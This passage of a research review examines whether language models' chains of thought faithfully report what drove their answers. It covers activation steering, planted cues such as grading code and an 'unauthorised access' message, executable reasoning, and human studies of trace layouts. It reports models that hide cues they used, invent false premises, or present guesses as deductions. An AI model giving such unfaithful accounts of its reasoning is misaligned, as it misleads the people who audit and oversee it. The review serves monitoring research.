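Cox and colleagues looked for a model's answer in its activations before the reasoning began. They asked five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a statement followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". They grouped the questions by the model's eventual answer and built an average-difference vector between "yes" and "no" from the activations at the final colon.

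They then scored new questions by how closely the activations matched this direction. For anachronisms and social rules, a question that the model later answered "yes" scored higher than one it later answered "no" at least about 99% of the time. The figure was 81 to 96% for sport and 69 to 88% for logic. Writing out the reasoning also helped most on logic, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%, so these models seem to have worked out more of their answers in the text when they needed to.

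A model can reach its answer before it writes a chain of thought and still explain that answer accurately. One of the sentences described a man talking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A model might detect the anachronism as it reads the sentence and later write it down as its reason, which would faithfully report what had produced the answer.

The models could usually answer without the written reasoning, but they often changed their early answer when the reasoning contradicted it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they instead replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake and implied the opposite answer, the models changed 52 to 78% of their answers about anachronisms.

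### What happens when steering changes the answer

Cox and colleagues next used the same direction to steer models from right answers to wrong ones, adding it at every token after the prompt. This changed more answers than adding random directions of the same length, especially in the larger models. At high strengths, even random directions changed about half of the answers, as guessing would.

The models often wrote reasons for their new answers. One model had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi. When steered toward "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. Another model, comparing the ages of three vehicles, correctly deduced that a sports car and a jeep were both older than a wagon, but then agreed that the sports car was the newest.

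GPT-5-mini sorted the steered wrong answers by whether the text contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from what the text said. A random sample of 200 came out like this:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| No false premise | 5 | 40 |
| At least one false premise | 47 | 108 |

78% of the texts contained a false premise, and in 74% the conclusion didn't follow. The sample contained only wrong answers, and a wrong answer to a clear question needs a false premise or a faulty step, so these figures don't show how often steering corrupts reasoning. The judge probably mislabeled the five apparently sound texts, since it changed 18.5% of its labels when it sorted the same sample again. The sample also includes texts produced at high steering strengths, where incoherent reasoning became more common. Sorting the mistakes the models made without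 steering the same way would have shown how much of the pattern was due to steering.

A conclusion that doesn't follow from the written argument is a clearer sign of unfaithfulness than an invented premise, since something other than that argument must have helped to produce the answer. Cox and colleagues left the steering on while the model wrote its answer, so the vector may have pushed the model directly toward "yes" or "no". An invented premise is harder to interpret. The vector may have led the model to write that Messi plays basketball, and the model may then have reasoned from that. The text would then accurately report the last stage of the reasoning and leave out only the steering.

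Cox and colleagues steered a model's answers rather than the form of its reasoning, but their results show a problem that could arise with either. A vector for deduction might also push the expense model toward refusing claims, and the model might then supply a policy that justifies the refusal. The explanation would read as a neat deduction, and readers couldn't tell from it that the model had chosen the policy to fit the refusal. A researcher could test for this by checking whether the vector changes answers even when the model writes no reasoning.

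The risk may be smaller in reasoning models. In GPT-OSS 20B, steering along the same kind of direction changed hardly any more answers than random steering did. This was true even for anachronisms, where the early activations still predicted the answer well. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models rely more on the text of their chain of thought, but acknowledge that their method may not work on these models.

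Reasoning models still write text that they don't seem to need. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each stage of the chain of thought, they trained a probe to predict the final answer from the activations so far, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the text had indicated an answer yet. On general knowledge questions, the probe could usually predict the answer long before Gemini found it in the text. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four answer options three times. The probe predicted the same answer with over 90% confidence from the start.

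On graduate-level science questions, the probe and Gemini improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between the rates at which the two gained accuracy as the text went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on general knowledge questions and 0.012 on science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. This supports Korbak and colleagues' argument that models need the text for hard problems. On easy problems, the text misrepresents how certain the model is, although the reasons it gives may still be the right ones.

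### Does the form of the reasoning matter?

Some features of form carry information about what is happening inside a model. Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden realisation in 4.5% of steps when the probe was less confident, compared with 2.0% when it was more confident. They couldn't find a consistent link between the timing of these steps and changes in the probe's confidence. Still, a reader who sees a model backtrack has some reason to think that it was unsure. Steering could destroy that evidence, because adding a vector for backtracking may make the model backtrack whether or not it is unsure.

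The form of a proof can also be misleading. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a competition problem, which was to find the positive whole numbers n for which a certain equation has solutions. Without extended thinking, the model tried one example for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer was right, but the model had presented a guess from a single case as a deduction. In a separate conversation, the same model recognised the step as invalid.

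The length of a chain of thought, which also counts as form in the looser sense, had almost no correlation with unfaithfulness across the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested on opposite questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became slightly less faithful when they raised its thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. With the smaller budget, it declined to answer some questions for lack of information, but with the larger one it invented reasons to say "yes" or "no".

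A more promising idea is to choose a form that a computer can execute. In 2023, Lyu and colleagues proposed that a model should translate a question into a program, in a language such as Python, and leave the solving to other software. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes the result as "verifiable faithfulness by construction". For the expense claim, the model might write:

cap = 150; cost = 180; refuse = cost > cap

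The software runs this text and returns "true", so the company should refuse the claim. The text has to affect the answer, because the answer comes from running it. If someone changes the cap to 200, the answer changes too.

The guarantee covers only what happens after the translation. *Logic-LM* (2023), which does the same with logic problems, promises faithful reasoning only if the model has translated the problem correctly, and *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) warns that models make translation mistakes. A wrong translation could also have a hidden cause. If the note about the careless employee led the model to write "cap = 100", the program would show how that cap led to a refusal, but not why the model chose it. This is still an improvement, because the auditor can compare one number with the policy and needn't wonder whether the model used that number.

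*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) tested what happens when a model writes a structure that software could execute but then works out the answer itself. In each task, the structure determines the answer. In one, a model grades a chemistry answer by filling in a list of true-or-false items, each worth some points. Suppose the items are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the model marks only the first two as true and gives a score of 5. If the researchers change the second item to false, the score should fall to 3.

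Twelve models did this task and three others: checking claims, checking statements against tables, and predicting the output of code. Their answers often matched their own structures but didn't follow the edited ones. On three of the four tasks, requiring a match both before and after the edit lowered the score by roughly 20 percentage points on average. The largest Qwen3 model's predictions about code matched its own step-by-step trace 74% of the time, but they matched both before and after an edit only 16% of the time.

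However, the code was still in the prompt, so an edited trace contradicted it. A model that ignores the edit and works out the output from the code answers the original question correctly. The test therefore shows that the model could reach the answer without relying on the trace, but not that it did so before the edit. This difference would matter to the expense auditor if she corrected the model's checklist and expected the decision to change accordingly.

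Somov and colleagues tried three remedies. Telling the models to trust the structure over everything else gave mixed results. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it raised the share of cases that matched both before and after the edit from 52% to 63% on chemistry marking, but lowered it from 31% to 21% on claim checking. Training the same model to prefer answers that followed the edits raised the chemistry figure to 73%, but the claim-checking figure was 29%. Having the model pass its structure to software that computed the answer worked best. In most cases, this cut the difference between the scores before and after editing to less than 3 percentage points, though the smallest models sometimes failed to copy the structure correctly.

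Executing a model's structured reasoning makes the answer depend on what the model wrote, within the limits of the translation into that structure. A structured layout alone doesn't do this. Execution suits deduction and calculation much better than abduction, where someone would first have to decide how strongly the evidence supports each explanation.

None of these studies compared the faithfulness of deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning on the same questions. Deduction is easier to test than the other two, though it may not be more faithful. If a researcher changes the hotel cap in the written argument from £150 to £200, a model that relies on the argument should approve the £180 bill. If the researcher changes the car park from empty to half full, the museum might still have been closed, so an unchanged answer would be weak evidence that the model had ignored the text.

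## Can steering make a chain of thought more faithful?

Tan and colleagues steered the form of a model's reasoning and suggested that this might make it more faithful. Other researchers have steered directly for faithfulness, mostly by pushing models to mention influences they would otherwise leave out. Nguyen and Cox find this attractive because steering might correct an unfaithful chain of thought, while a probe or monitor can only diagnose one. They also see an advantage over retraining, which might correct the problem too but can teach a model to leave revealing information out of its reasoning.

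### What it means to recover 46%

*Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots, 2026) found that the middle and later layers of reasoning models encode faithfulness, to some extent, as a direction. Steering along this direction recovered up to 46% of monitorability, with side effects below 5%.

A chain of thought is monitorable if a reader can tell from it what is driving the model's behaviour. Monitorability is close to faithfulness but less demanding. OpenAI gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A reader who knows this can still follow the calculation.

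According to Nguyen and Cox, the recovery rate counts only the responses that were unfaithful before steering. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each ending with the user's guess, and mentions the guess in 60 responses. If steering makes it mention the guess in 18 of the other 40, the recovery rate is 45%. If the model also stops mentioning the guess in 3 of the original 60, those 3 are counted in a separate figure for side effects, and the total number of mentions rises from 60 to 75.

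Some recovery can happen by chance, because any disturbance that makes the model write a different response will add a mention of the guess to some responses that lacked one. It will also remove the mention from others. Occhipinti and colleagues report low side effects, which suggests that most of their recovery didn't happen this way. Still, the 46% recovery rate was their best result, not a typical one.

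### Three models and four cues

Nguyen and Cox tested whether this success carries over to other models, questions and cues. They used Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B, and took multiple-choice questions from MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), BBH (hard reasoning tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Each prompt included one of four cues, all of which pointed to a wrong option:

- a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C;
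- metadata that lists C as the answer, with a success rate of 89%;
- a piece of grading code that accepts C;
- a message telling the model that it has gained unauthorised access to the system and that the answer is C.

They tried all four cues on GPQA but only the professor cue on MMLU and BBH. They also built the steering vector in four ways. The first was the usual average difference between responses that mentioned the cue and responses that didn't. The second took the same difference between texts written from templates, so nobody had to generate or label any responses. For the other two, an optimiser adjusted the vector until the model was likely to write a chosen passage. In one, the passage mentioned the specific cue, and in the other, it only stated an intention to consider the hints in the problem.

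The researchers added the vector at every token of the response, and GPT-5 nano judged whether the chain of thought mentioned the cue. Because they ran each prompt with and without steering, they could count the responses that converted, meaning that the model began to mention the cue, and those that regressed, meaning that it stopped. For n prompts,

change in mentions = (converted − regressed)/n.

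For example, Nguyen and Cox gave 137 GPQA questions to Gemma-3 12B with the message about unauthorised access. They report that 0.28 converted and 0.09 regressed, for a net change of 0.18. The change isn't 0.19 because the shares are rounded. The only whole-number counts that fit all three figures are 38 converted and 13 regressed, and (38 − 13)/137 ≈ 0.18. Unlike a recovery rate, this measure is zero when as many answers regress as convert.

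These are the results for Gemma-3 12B with vectors built from average differences:

| Questions and cue | Converted | Regressed | Change in mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, professor | 0.29 | 0.03 | +0.26 |
| BBH, professor | 0.13 | 0.03 | +0.10 |
| GPQA, professor | 0.22 | 0.16 | +0.06 |
| GPQA, metadata | 0.19 | 0.15 | +0.04 |
| GPQA, grading code | 0.15 | 0.15 | +0.01 |
| GPQA, unauthorised access | 0.28 | 0.09 | +0.18 |

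The effect was clear on MMLU and BBH, but on GPQA with the professor the margin of error was 0.09, larger than the effect. With the grading code, steering changed what the model disclosed in about 30% of responses without increasing disclosure overall. Half of those changes would have counted as successes in a recovery rate.

The two smaller models hardly improved. Across the four cues on GPQA, the change ranged from −0.07 to +0.02 for Gemma-3 4B and from −0.04 to +0.06 for Qwen. Three models are too few to show that size is the reason, especially as they come from two families.

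When steering worked, the source of the vector made little difference. All four methods raised mentions on MMLU by 0.24 to 0.28 in Gemma-3 12B, and a vector built from one cue did about as well on another cue as that cue's own vector. In Qwen, vectors built from MMLU and BBH had little effect on those questions but increased mentions on GPQA. The transfer between cues is evidence against the simplest worry about wording, because a vector that only made "professor" more likely wouldn't lead a model to mention grading code. The results also support Venkatesh and Kurapath's warning that similar effects don't imply a single underlying direction, since the optimised vectors were almost at right angles to the average differences but worked about equally well.

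### Did the cue matter to the answer?

Mentioning a cue makes a chain of thought more faithful only if the cue influenced the answer. Steering might instead make a model mention a cue it ignored, or rely on the cue more. Nguyen and Cox therefore also measured cue use, the share of responses that chose the option the cue pointed to, and hidden cue use, the share of those responses that didn't mention the cue.

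On MMLU, hidden cue use in Gemma-3 12B fell from 0.31 to 0.05, while cue use rose slightly, from 0.32 to 0.35. This is the best evidence so far that steering can make a model disclose an influence without strengthening it. Hidden cue use fell less on BBH, from 0.33 to 0.23, and barely changed on GPQA with the same cue, from 0.39 to 0.37.

On MMLU, the vector made the model disclose more of the cues it followed, but also mention more cues it hadn't followed. With 160 test questions, these rates mean that the model followed the cue in about 51 responses before steering, 16 of them without mentioning it, and in about 56 afterwards, 3 of them without mentioning it. Total mentions rose from about 99 to 142. About 18 of the extra mentions came in responses that followed the cue, and about 25, more than half, came in responses that chose another option.

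Those mentions may be accurate. A sentence like "the professor favours C, but the calculation gives B" is an accurate report if the model considered the cue and rejected it, but not if it never considered the cue. The judge only checked whether a response showed awareness of the cue, so we can't tell from the scores which is true. On GPQA with the professor cue, Nguyen and Cox conclude that the gains came mostly in responses that hadn't used the cue.

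The measure of cue use is imperfect too. A model might choose the cued option through a mistake unrelated to the cue. This is probably uncommon, because 76 to 87% of all wrong answers were the cued option, and on four-option questions only about a third of unrelated mistakes would be. The measure also misses cases where the cue influences a model that ends up choosing a different option.

Even when a model follows a cue and mentions it, the rest of its account may be false. For example, it could write that the professor's view confirms its calculation when the calculation played no part in its answer. Nguyen and Cox acknowledge that mentioning a cue doesn't establish faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

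### The costs and limits of steering for disclosure

Steering changed accuracy little in most settings. The largest drop, 7 percentage points, was on MMLU, where steering worked best and the cue had already lowered accuracy from 81% to about 65%. Steering also made the models loop or become incoherent more often, by 2 to 3 percentage points on average.

Nguyen and Cox used a probe to choose the layer for each setting. They call this a weak criterion because every probe fitted its training data perfectly but did less well on new questions. For Gemma-3 12B, they used layer 10 for MMLU, layer 3 for BBH and layer 15 for GPQA with the professor, so the stronger effect on MMLU might be due to the layer rather than the questions. One judge produced all the labels, and nobody had checked it against people. Nguyen and Cox got similar results with the three steering strengths they tried, so they can't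 say how little steering would be enough or how much would be too much.

They also did not steer with random vectors. Their measure partly makes up for this by subtracting the regressions that random disturbance should cause. But noise could also make a model wordier, and a wordier response has more chances to mention everything in the prompt.

### Comparing explanations with activations

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's explanations with information decoded from its activations, whereas planted-cue tests compare a text with something known about the prompt. It used questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to work out that the director of the film *Persona* came from Sweden, a model would first have to identify him as Ingmar Bergman.

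After a model answered a question, the researchers asked it for a simple explanation, and a second model identified the link that the explanation named. The researchers then inserted activations from the original question into a new prompt that asked the model to describe what those activations represented. They counted the explanation as faithful if any of these descriptions mentioned the named link. The model gave its explanations after answering, so they aren't chains of thought.

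Bhan and colleagues steered three Gemma 2 models with a vector built from the average difference between faithful and unfaithful explanations. This made 8.7 to 11.1% of the unfaithful explanations faithful. Subtracting a vector for hallucination converted nearly as many, 8.5 to 10.0%, while subtracting one for deception converted only about 4%. These figures don't count faithful explanations that steering made unfaithful. Without random vectors for comparison, it is hard to say how many of the converted explanations would have become faithful under arbitrary steering, but the 4% gives a rough idea.

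The average combines very different results for different kinds of failure. One model correctly gave William Chomsky as the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse, but explained that her husband was the linguist Morris Halle. Its activations had pointed to Noam Chomsky, and steering changed the explanation to name him. In cases like this, where the activations showed the right intermediate answer but the explanation was wrong and left it out, steering made 40 to 58% of explanations faithful. It made 1 to 2% faithful when the explanation already named the right intermediate answer but the activations showed no trace of it.

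This pattern makes sense if steering helps a model state a reason it already has, since a model can't report a reason it doesn't have, however it words the explanation. The average is low partly because cases like Carol Chomsky's made up only 3 to 6% of the correct answers. In the few conversions where the explanation was already right, steering didn't improve it. The named link stayed the same, so the decoded activations must have changed. That could be chance variation in the decoding, or steering may have brought the activations into line with the explanation.

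Finding a link in the activations also doesn't show that the model used it. A model might represent Bergman and still answer "Sweden" from a direct association with the film. Conversely, the decoding could miss a link that the model did use. Bhan and colleagues found the right link in the Gemma models' activations for only 48 to 65% of correct answers.

### Faithfulness to a document

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, use "faithful" in a third sense, in which a summary is faithful if it reports the claims in its source. They wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of research announcements. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which models would tend to accept in one and reject in the other. One document claimed that nuclear radiation causes immediate death at any dose. In its summary, GPT-4o wrote that the study had found evidence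 against this claim, even though the researchers had told it not to correct anything.

In Gemma-3 27B, Zahraei and colleagues compared activations from the two versions of a document and steered the model along the direction that separated them. Steering raised the share of faithful outputs from 76% to 93% on 100 cases. The sample is small, but the confidence intervals didn't overlap. On a smaller set, the effect grew with steering strength, peaked, and then collapsed at about twice the best strength. They therefore caution against treating the direction as a clean control.

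They call it an "override direction" rather than a faithfulness direction. When they converted it into token scores at a late layer, one end favoured "according" and its translations, and the other favoured words like "despite" and "unfortunately". The direction may therefore control whether the model reports a source or argues with it. However, the same method gave nothing readable at the layer they steered.

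A model can be faithful in this sense and unfaithful in the others, or the reverse. When Zahraei and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason before summarising, it often argued in its reasoning that the document was misinformation, then declined to report the claim. That reasoning may have accurately described why the model declined, even though the summary was unfaithful to the document. Conversely, the expense model could quote the company's policy word for word but refuse the expense claim because of the note about a careless employee. So the rise from 76% to 93% is not evidence that the model disclosed more of the causes of its answers.

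### Changing the answer's dependence on the text

All three studies tried to change what a model writes. Another way to make an explanation true is to make the model do what the explanation says. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports that models often write reasoning steps without performing them internally, sometimes including steps in which they seem to check their own work. Steering along what the paper calls a TrueThinking direction could make a model follow a written step or disregard it.

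This comes closer to condition 3, because it concerns what produced the answer. If the expense model had cited the hotel cap without using it, steering of this kind might make it use the cap, and the same explanation would become more accurate. But the note about the employee might still influence the decision without being mentioned in the text. Steering would also have to override any answer the model had already reached. Cox and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models often reach an answer before they write any reasoning.

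### Why disclosure doesn't settle the question of form

These experiments steered whether a model mentions a cue, names a link, reports a source or follows a written step, so none of them shows that steering a model toward deduction, induction or abduction makes its reasoning more faithful. No study, including the one by Tan and colleagues, seems to have steered the form of reasoning and measured faithfulness in the same experiment.

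Research on steering layout has the same gap. In a LessWrong post, abhayesian describes training a single vector to make the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b follow instructions for formatting its chain of thought. On instructions that weren't used in training, compliance rose from 1.6% to 14.3%, about the same as the 13.9% reached by retraining. Most of the gain came from a few kinds of instruction, and the steered model wrote more and broke down more often. These figures measure compliance, not faithfulness, and the two could conflict, because a model that can format its reasoning as instructed may also be better able to leave things out.

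The separate results don't show that one vector could improve both form and disclosure. A deductive form might discourage disclosure. An argument from the hotel cap has an obvious place for the cap and the bill, but none for the note that influenced the model. A looser explanation could easily add that the note raised doubts. On the other hand, if the model actually reasons from the cap, the note may influence it less, which would leave less to disclose.

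Researchers could test both possibilities by planting a cue in problems that allow several forms of reasoning, then steering only the form. They would record the form of each response, whether the answer followed the cue and whether the text mentioned it, and compare these results with unsteered runs and runs steered with random vectors. They could also try adding a disclosure vector, but only at low strengths, because the output collapsed when Sahoo and colleagues added two vectors at once.

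The result of such an experiment could depend on the choice of measure. Suppose the note sways 40 of 100 expense decisions without steering, and the model mentions it in 10 of those 40. Steering toward deduction reduces the swayed decisions to 10, and the model mentions the note in only 1 of them. Hidden use, as Nguyen and Cox define it, rises from 75% (30 of 40) to 90% (9 of 10), which looks like a loss of faithfulness. Yet the number of decisions with a hidden influence falls from 30 to 9. An employee whose claim was swayed by the note is now less likely to find out, but an auditor reviewing all 100 decisions faces far fewer hidden influences.

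## Which layouts of reasoning help people check an answer?

A chain of thought could report every influence on an answer and still leave readers unable to tell whether the answer is right. Condition 4 requires the text to help readers judge answers. Most of the relevant experiments varied layout (form in the looser sense), such as whether a model states a plan before it starts. The researchers produced these layouts with prompts or with software that displayed the same text differently, and none of the experiments used steering.

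### Six layouts and a planted mistake

Lim and colleagues compared six layouts of reasoning by GPT-5. Suppose an employee stays two nights in a hotel at £180 a night, and the company's policy caps hotels at £150. The model has to say how much the company should pay. In the six layouts, its response might look like this:

- Direct answer: "£300", from a prompt that doesn't ask for reasoning.
- Plain steps: "The cap is £150 a night. The employee stayed two nights. 2 × 150 = 300, so the company pays £300."
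- Several attempts: separately written solutions, with the most common answer winning a vote.
- Plan then solve: "Plan: find the nightly cap, then multiply it by the number of nights. Solution: the cap is £150, and 2 × 150 = 300."
- Subproblems: "What does the company pay per night? £150. What does it pay for two nights? £300."
- Template: "For capped expenses, multiply the nights by the price or the cap, whichever is lower. Here, 2 × 150 = 300."

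The real problems were school maths, factual questions that required combining several passages, and puzzles in logic and arithmetic. Of 140 problems, the researchers kept only the 27 that GPT-5 got right in all six layouts. The solutions averaged about four steps. They also made 42 altered versions of nine of the problems, each with one planted mistake. The mistake was either a wrong calculation, such as "2 × 150 = 350", or a premise that contradicted the problem.

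Fifty people recruited in university classes each saw one problem in all six layouts and looked for mistakes. Only some versions contained a planted mistake. For each version, they named a faulty step, said there was no error, or said they couldn't tell.

A false alarm occurs when a reader treats a correct trace as faulty. If 20 people read the correct expense calculation and 3 of them object to a step, the false-alarm rate is 15%. Lim and colleagues also counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm. Of the readers who name a step in an altered trace, location accuracy is the share who name the faulty one. If 18 people name a step in the version with "2 × 150 = 350", and 9 of them name the multiplication, location accuracy is 50%. An auditor who raises many false alarms wastes time querying good decisions, and an auditor who can't locate a mistake won't know what to fix.

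| Layout | Noticed a planted mistake | False alarms | Correct location | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 |
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 11 |
| Several attempts | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 0 |
| Plan then solve | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 13 |
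| Subproblems | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 7 |

The other five participants saw no difference between the layouts. Readers noticed more than 90% of the planted mistakes in every layout, so the layouts differed mainly in how accurately readers located the mistakes and how often they objected to correct reasoning (false alarms). Plain steps did best on both measures. The most popular layout, plan then solve, had the second-highest false-alarm rate and the second-lowest location accuracy.

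Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences diverge from their performance. The divergence is smaller than it sounds, because readers preferred plan then solve by only two votes and answered some narrower questions well. They most often chose plain steps as the layout that made mistakes easiest to detect, and subproblems as the one that made them easiest to locate. Subproblems came second on location accuracy, but readers seem to have missed that they also produced the most false alarms.

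The clearest mismatch was between people's confidence and their ratings. Sixteen people said plan then solve made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, and only four said plain steps did. But on a separate problem, plain steps had the highest average ratings for ease of understanding (4.12 out of 5, against 3.62 for plan then solve) and for willingness to rely on the reasoning (4.04 against 3.88). That problem contained no planted mistakes, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people would have relied less on faulty reasoning.

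The team also asked readers which step mattered most. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, no layout scored above 0.37. Explicit structure didn't help readers agree, as plan then solve scored 0.26 and the template 0.11.

### How much depends on a few readers

Each percentage for plain steps and plan then solve comes from 21 to 26 judgements. Lim and colleagues report no significance tests on these rates, but their counts allow one. If the two layouts were equally prone to false alarms, a gap as large as 2 against 5 out of 26 would occur about 42% of the time. For location accuracy, the figure is about 0.4%, which is much stronger evidence of a difference. Even so, six layouts give 15 pairs, and the widest gap among that many is usually partly due to chance.

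There were also few altered traces. Plan then solve had only six, so one awkwardly placed mistake could account for several misses. For example, if a plan misstates the cap and the solution repeats the wrong figure, a reader who blames the solution has found a real problem but could still be marked wrong. Participants also had to classify the mistakes they located. None of the 12 who located one in a planned trace classified it correctly, compared with 10 of 21 for plain steps. This may be because the mistakes planted in the planned traces were unusual, rather than because of the layout.

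The design probably made mistakes easier to notice than in ordinary use, where an auditor usually sees only one version. Someone who has already read that 2 × 150 = 300 needs little help to reject 350 in the next version. This could explain why readers did so well even with a direct answer.

The study also used only one model, and its participants came from classes taught by one of the researchers. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that each layout came from a different prompt, so the traces differ in length, wording and detail as well as structure. They planted mistakes in the factual questions for only two of the layouts, subproblems and the template, so comparisons between these two and the other four mix differences in layout with differences in task.

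### Steps that readers can check one at a time

Schröppel, in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, designed a layout specifically for checking, and tested it on mistakes that a model had made by itself. The idea was that people struggle with ordinary traces because they have to keep the whole solution in mind while they check each part. In this layout, every step repeats whatever the reader needs to judge it, and tags label each part as a goal, a premise or a result. A step from the hotel example might read:

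Goal: find the payment for two nights. Premise: the company pays at most £150 a night. Premise: the employee stayed two nights. Result: 2 × £150 = £300.

The software displayed the steps separately, and clicking on a part highlighted the earlier parts it depended on. Eighty online participants each judged four of Llama 3.3 70B's solutions to school maths problems, two right and two wrong. Thirty-seven saw the new layout and 43 saw standard chains of thought. When participants rejected a solution, they wrote a correction at the step they thought was wrong, and the model redid the rest.

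| | Tagged, self-contained steps | Standard trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Share of solutions judged correctly | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Share of wrong solutions successfully corrected | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The differences in ease and usefulness were statistically significant, and the other three were not. But Schröppel tested the two performance measures for change in either direction and the ratings only for improvement, which makes significance easier to reach. The difference in usefulness would probably not have been significant if it had also been tested in both directions.

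The difference isn't significant, but the standard errors are large enough that the new layout could plausibly lower judging accuracy by as much as 17 percentage points or raise it by as much as 5. The study therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but it doesn't show that the layout does harm.

The correction figures are weaker evidence because they include only people who had recognised at least one wrong solution. That was 13 of the 37 people with the new layout (about a third) and 24 of the 43 with standard traces (over half). A gap that large between the groups would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

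Length may be part of the reason. Llama's tagged solutions averaged 1,089 tokens, including the tags, compared with 345 for standard ones. Schröppel suggests that the extra reading may have cancelled out the benefit of clearer steps. The model was no less accurate with the tagged layout, scoring 95.9% compared with 95.3% for the standard one, so any disadvantage was to the readers. The experiment changed the wording, tags and display together, so we can't tell which change people liked or which one slowed them down.

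### Readable traces and traces that train models well

Developers also use reasoning traces to train other models. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked whether the traces that work best for this are also the ones that people find easiest to understand. They used questions about which facts in a short passage were true at the same time, and four kinds of text to accompany the answers:

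- raw traces from DeepSeek-R1;
- summaries of those traces by GPT-4o-mini;
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the trace and the answer in front of it;
- correct traces generated by a program that picked out the relevant facts.

The researchers trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each kind of text. The raw traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, while the program's correct traces were among the least effective.

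They then had 100 people rate five examples each, with 25 people per kind of text. The raw traces averaged about 3.4 out of 5 on questions such as whether the reader could follow each step and anticipate the next. The program's traces scored between 4.6 and 4.9, and the summaries and explanations mostly fell in between. People rated the mental effort of reading the raw traces at 4.65 out of 5, compared with 2.31 for the program's traces.

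Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve performance, and write separate explanations for users. Their results support the view that one text may not serve both purposes well. But separate explanations make condition 3 harder to meet. A summary or later explanation can't have influenced the answer, and the program's traces didn't come from a reasoning model. The texts that people found easiest to understand were therefore the least likely to report what had produced an answer. The questionnaire measured "faithfulness" by asking whether the reasoning had gaps and agreed with the passage. Readers can judge both without knowing anything about the model's computation.

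Nobody in the study had to find a mistake, so a high rating doesn't establish that a short text pointing to the relevant fact is easy to check, though it ought to be. The training result shows that long, untidy traces can be good material for teaching a model, but it doesn't show that a model must write untidily to reason well.

### The same reasoning in a different display

Felder and colleagues' tool, ReTrace, changes how DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is displayed without changing the original text. Another model divides each reasoning trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the first answer, and summarises each phase. Readers see the phases as nested boxes or along a timeline, and can click through to the original text.

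Eighteen people used both displays and the raw text, each with a different question. All but one preferred one of the displays to the raw text. With the displays, people wrote better summaries of the model's strategy, with a median score of 1.5 out of 2 compared with 1.0 for raw text. They also estimated more accurately how much of the trace was checking, with a median error of 0.3 percentage points instead of 14.6. The displays showed that proportion directly, so this result is less impressive than it looks.

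People didn't judge the answers any better with the new layouts. Seventeen of 18 judged correctly with the raw text, 17 with the boxes and 16 with the timeline. The questions were easy, so there was almost no room to improve. One asked how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May, which most people can work out without reading a trace. ReTrace helped people understand the text, but we can't tell from this study whether that would help them catch a wrong answer.

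*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that presentation can improve checking. In this study, 125 students received solutions to school maths problems, many with planted mistakes, in one of four displays. The displays presented the same reasoning as ordinary text, as separate steps with coloured highlights, as lines of simple code, or as a graph linking each quantity to those it came from.

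| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Mistakes located |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained a mistake, so a student who rejected all ten would have judged 90% correctly, more than any group did. The first column could therefore partly reflect suspicion. The second column is harder to explain that way, because a suspicious student still has to find the step with the mistake. Since each student saw only one correct solution, the study provides little evidence about how often students reject correct solutions.

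The students also rated the graph highest for understanding, spotting mistakes and overall satisfaction, so the most popular display can also be the most effective.

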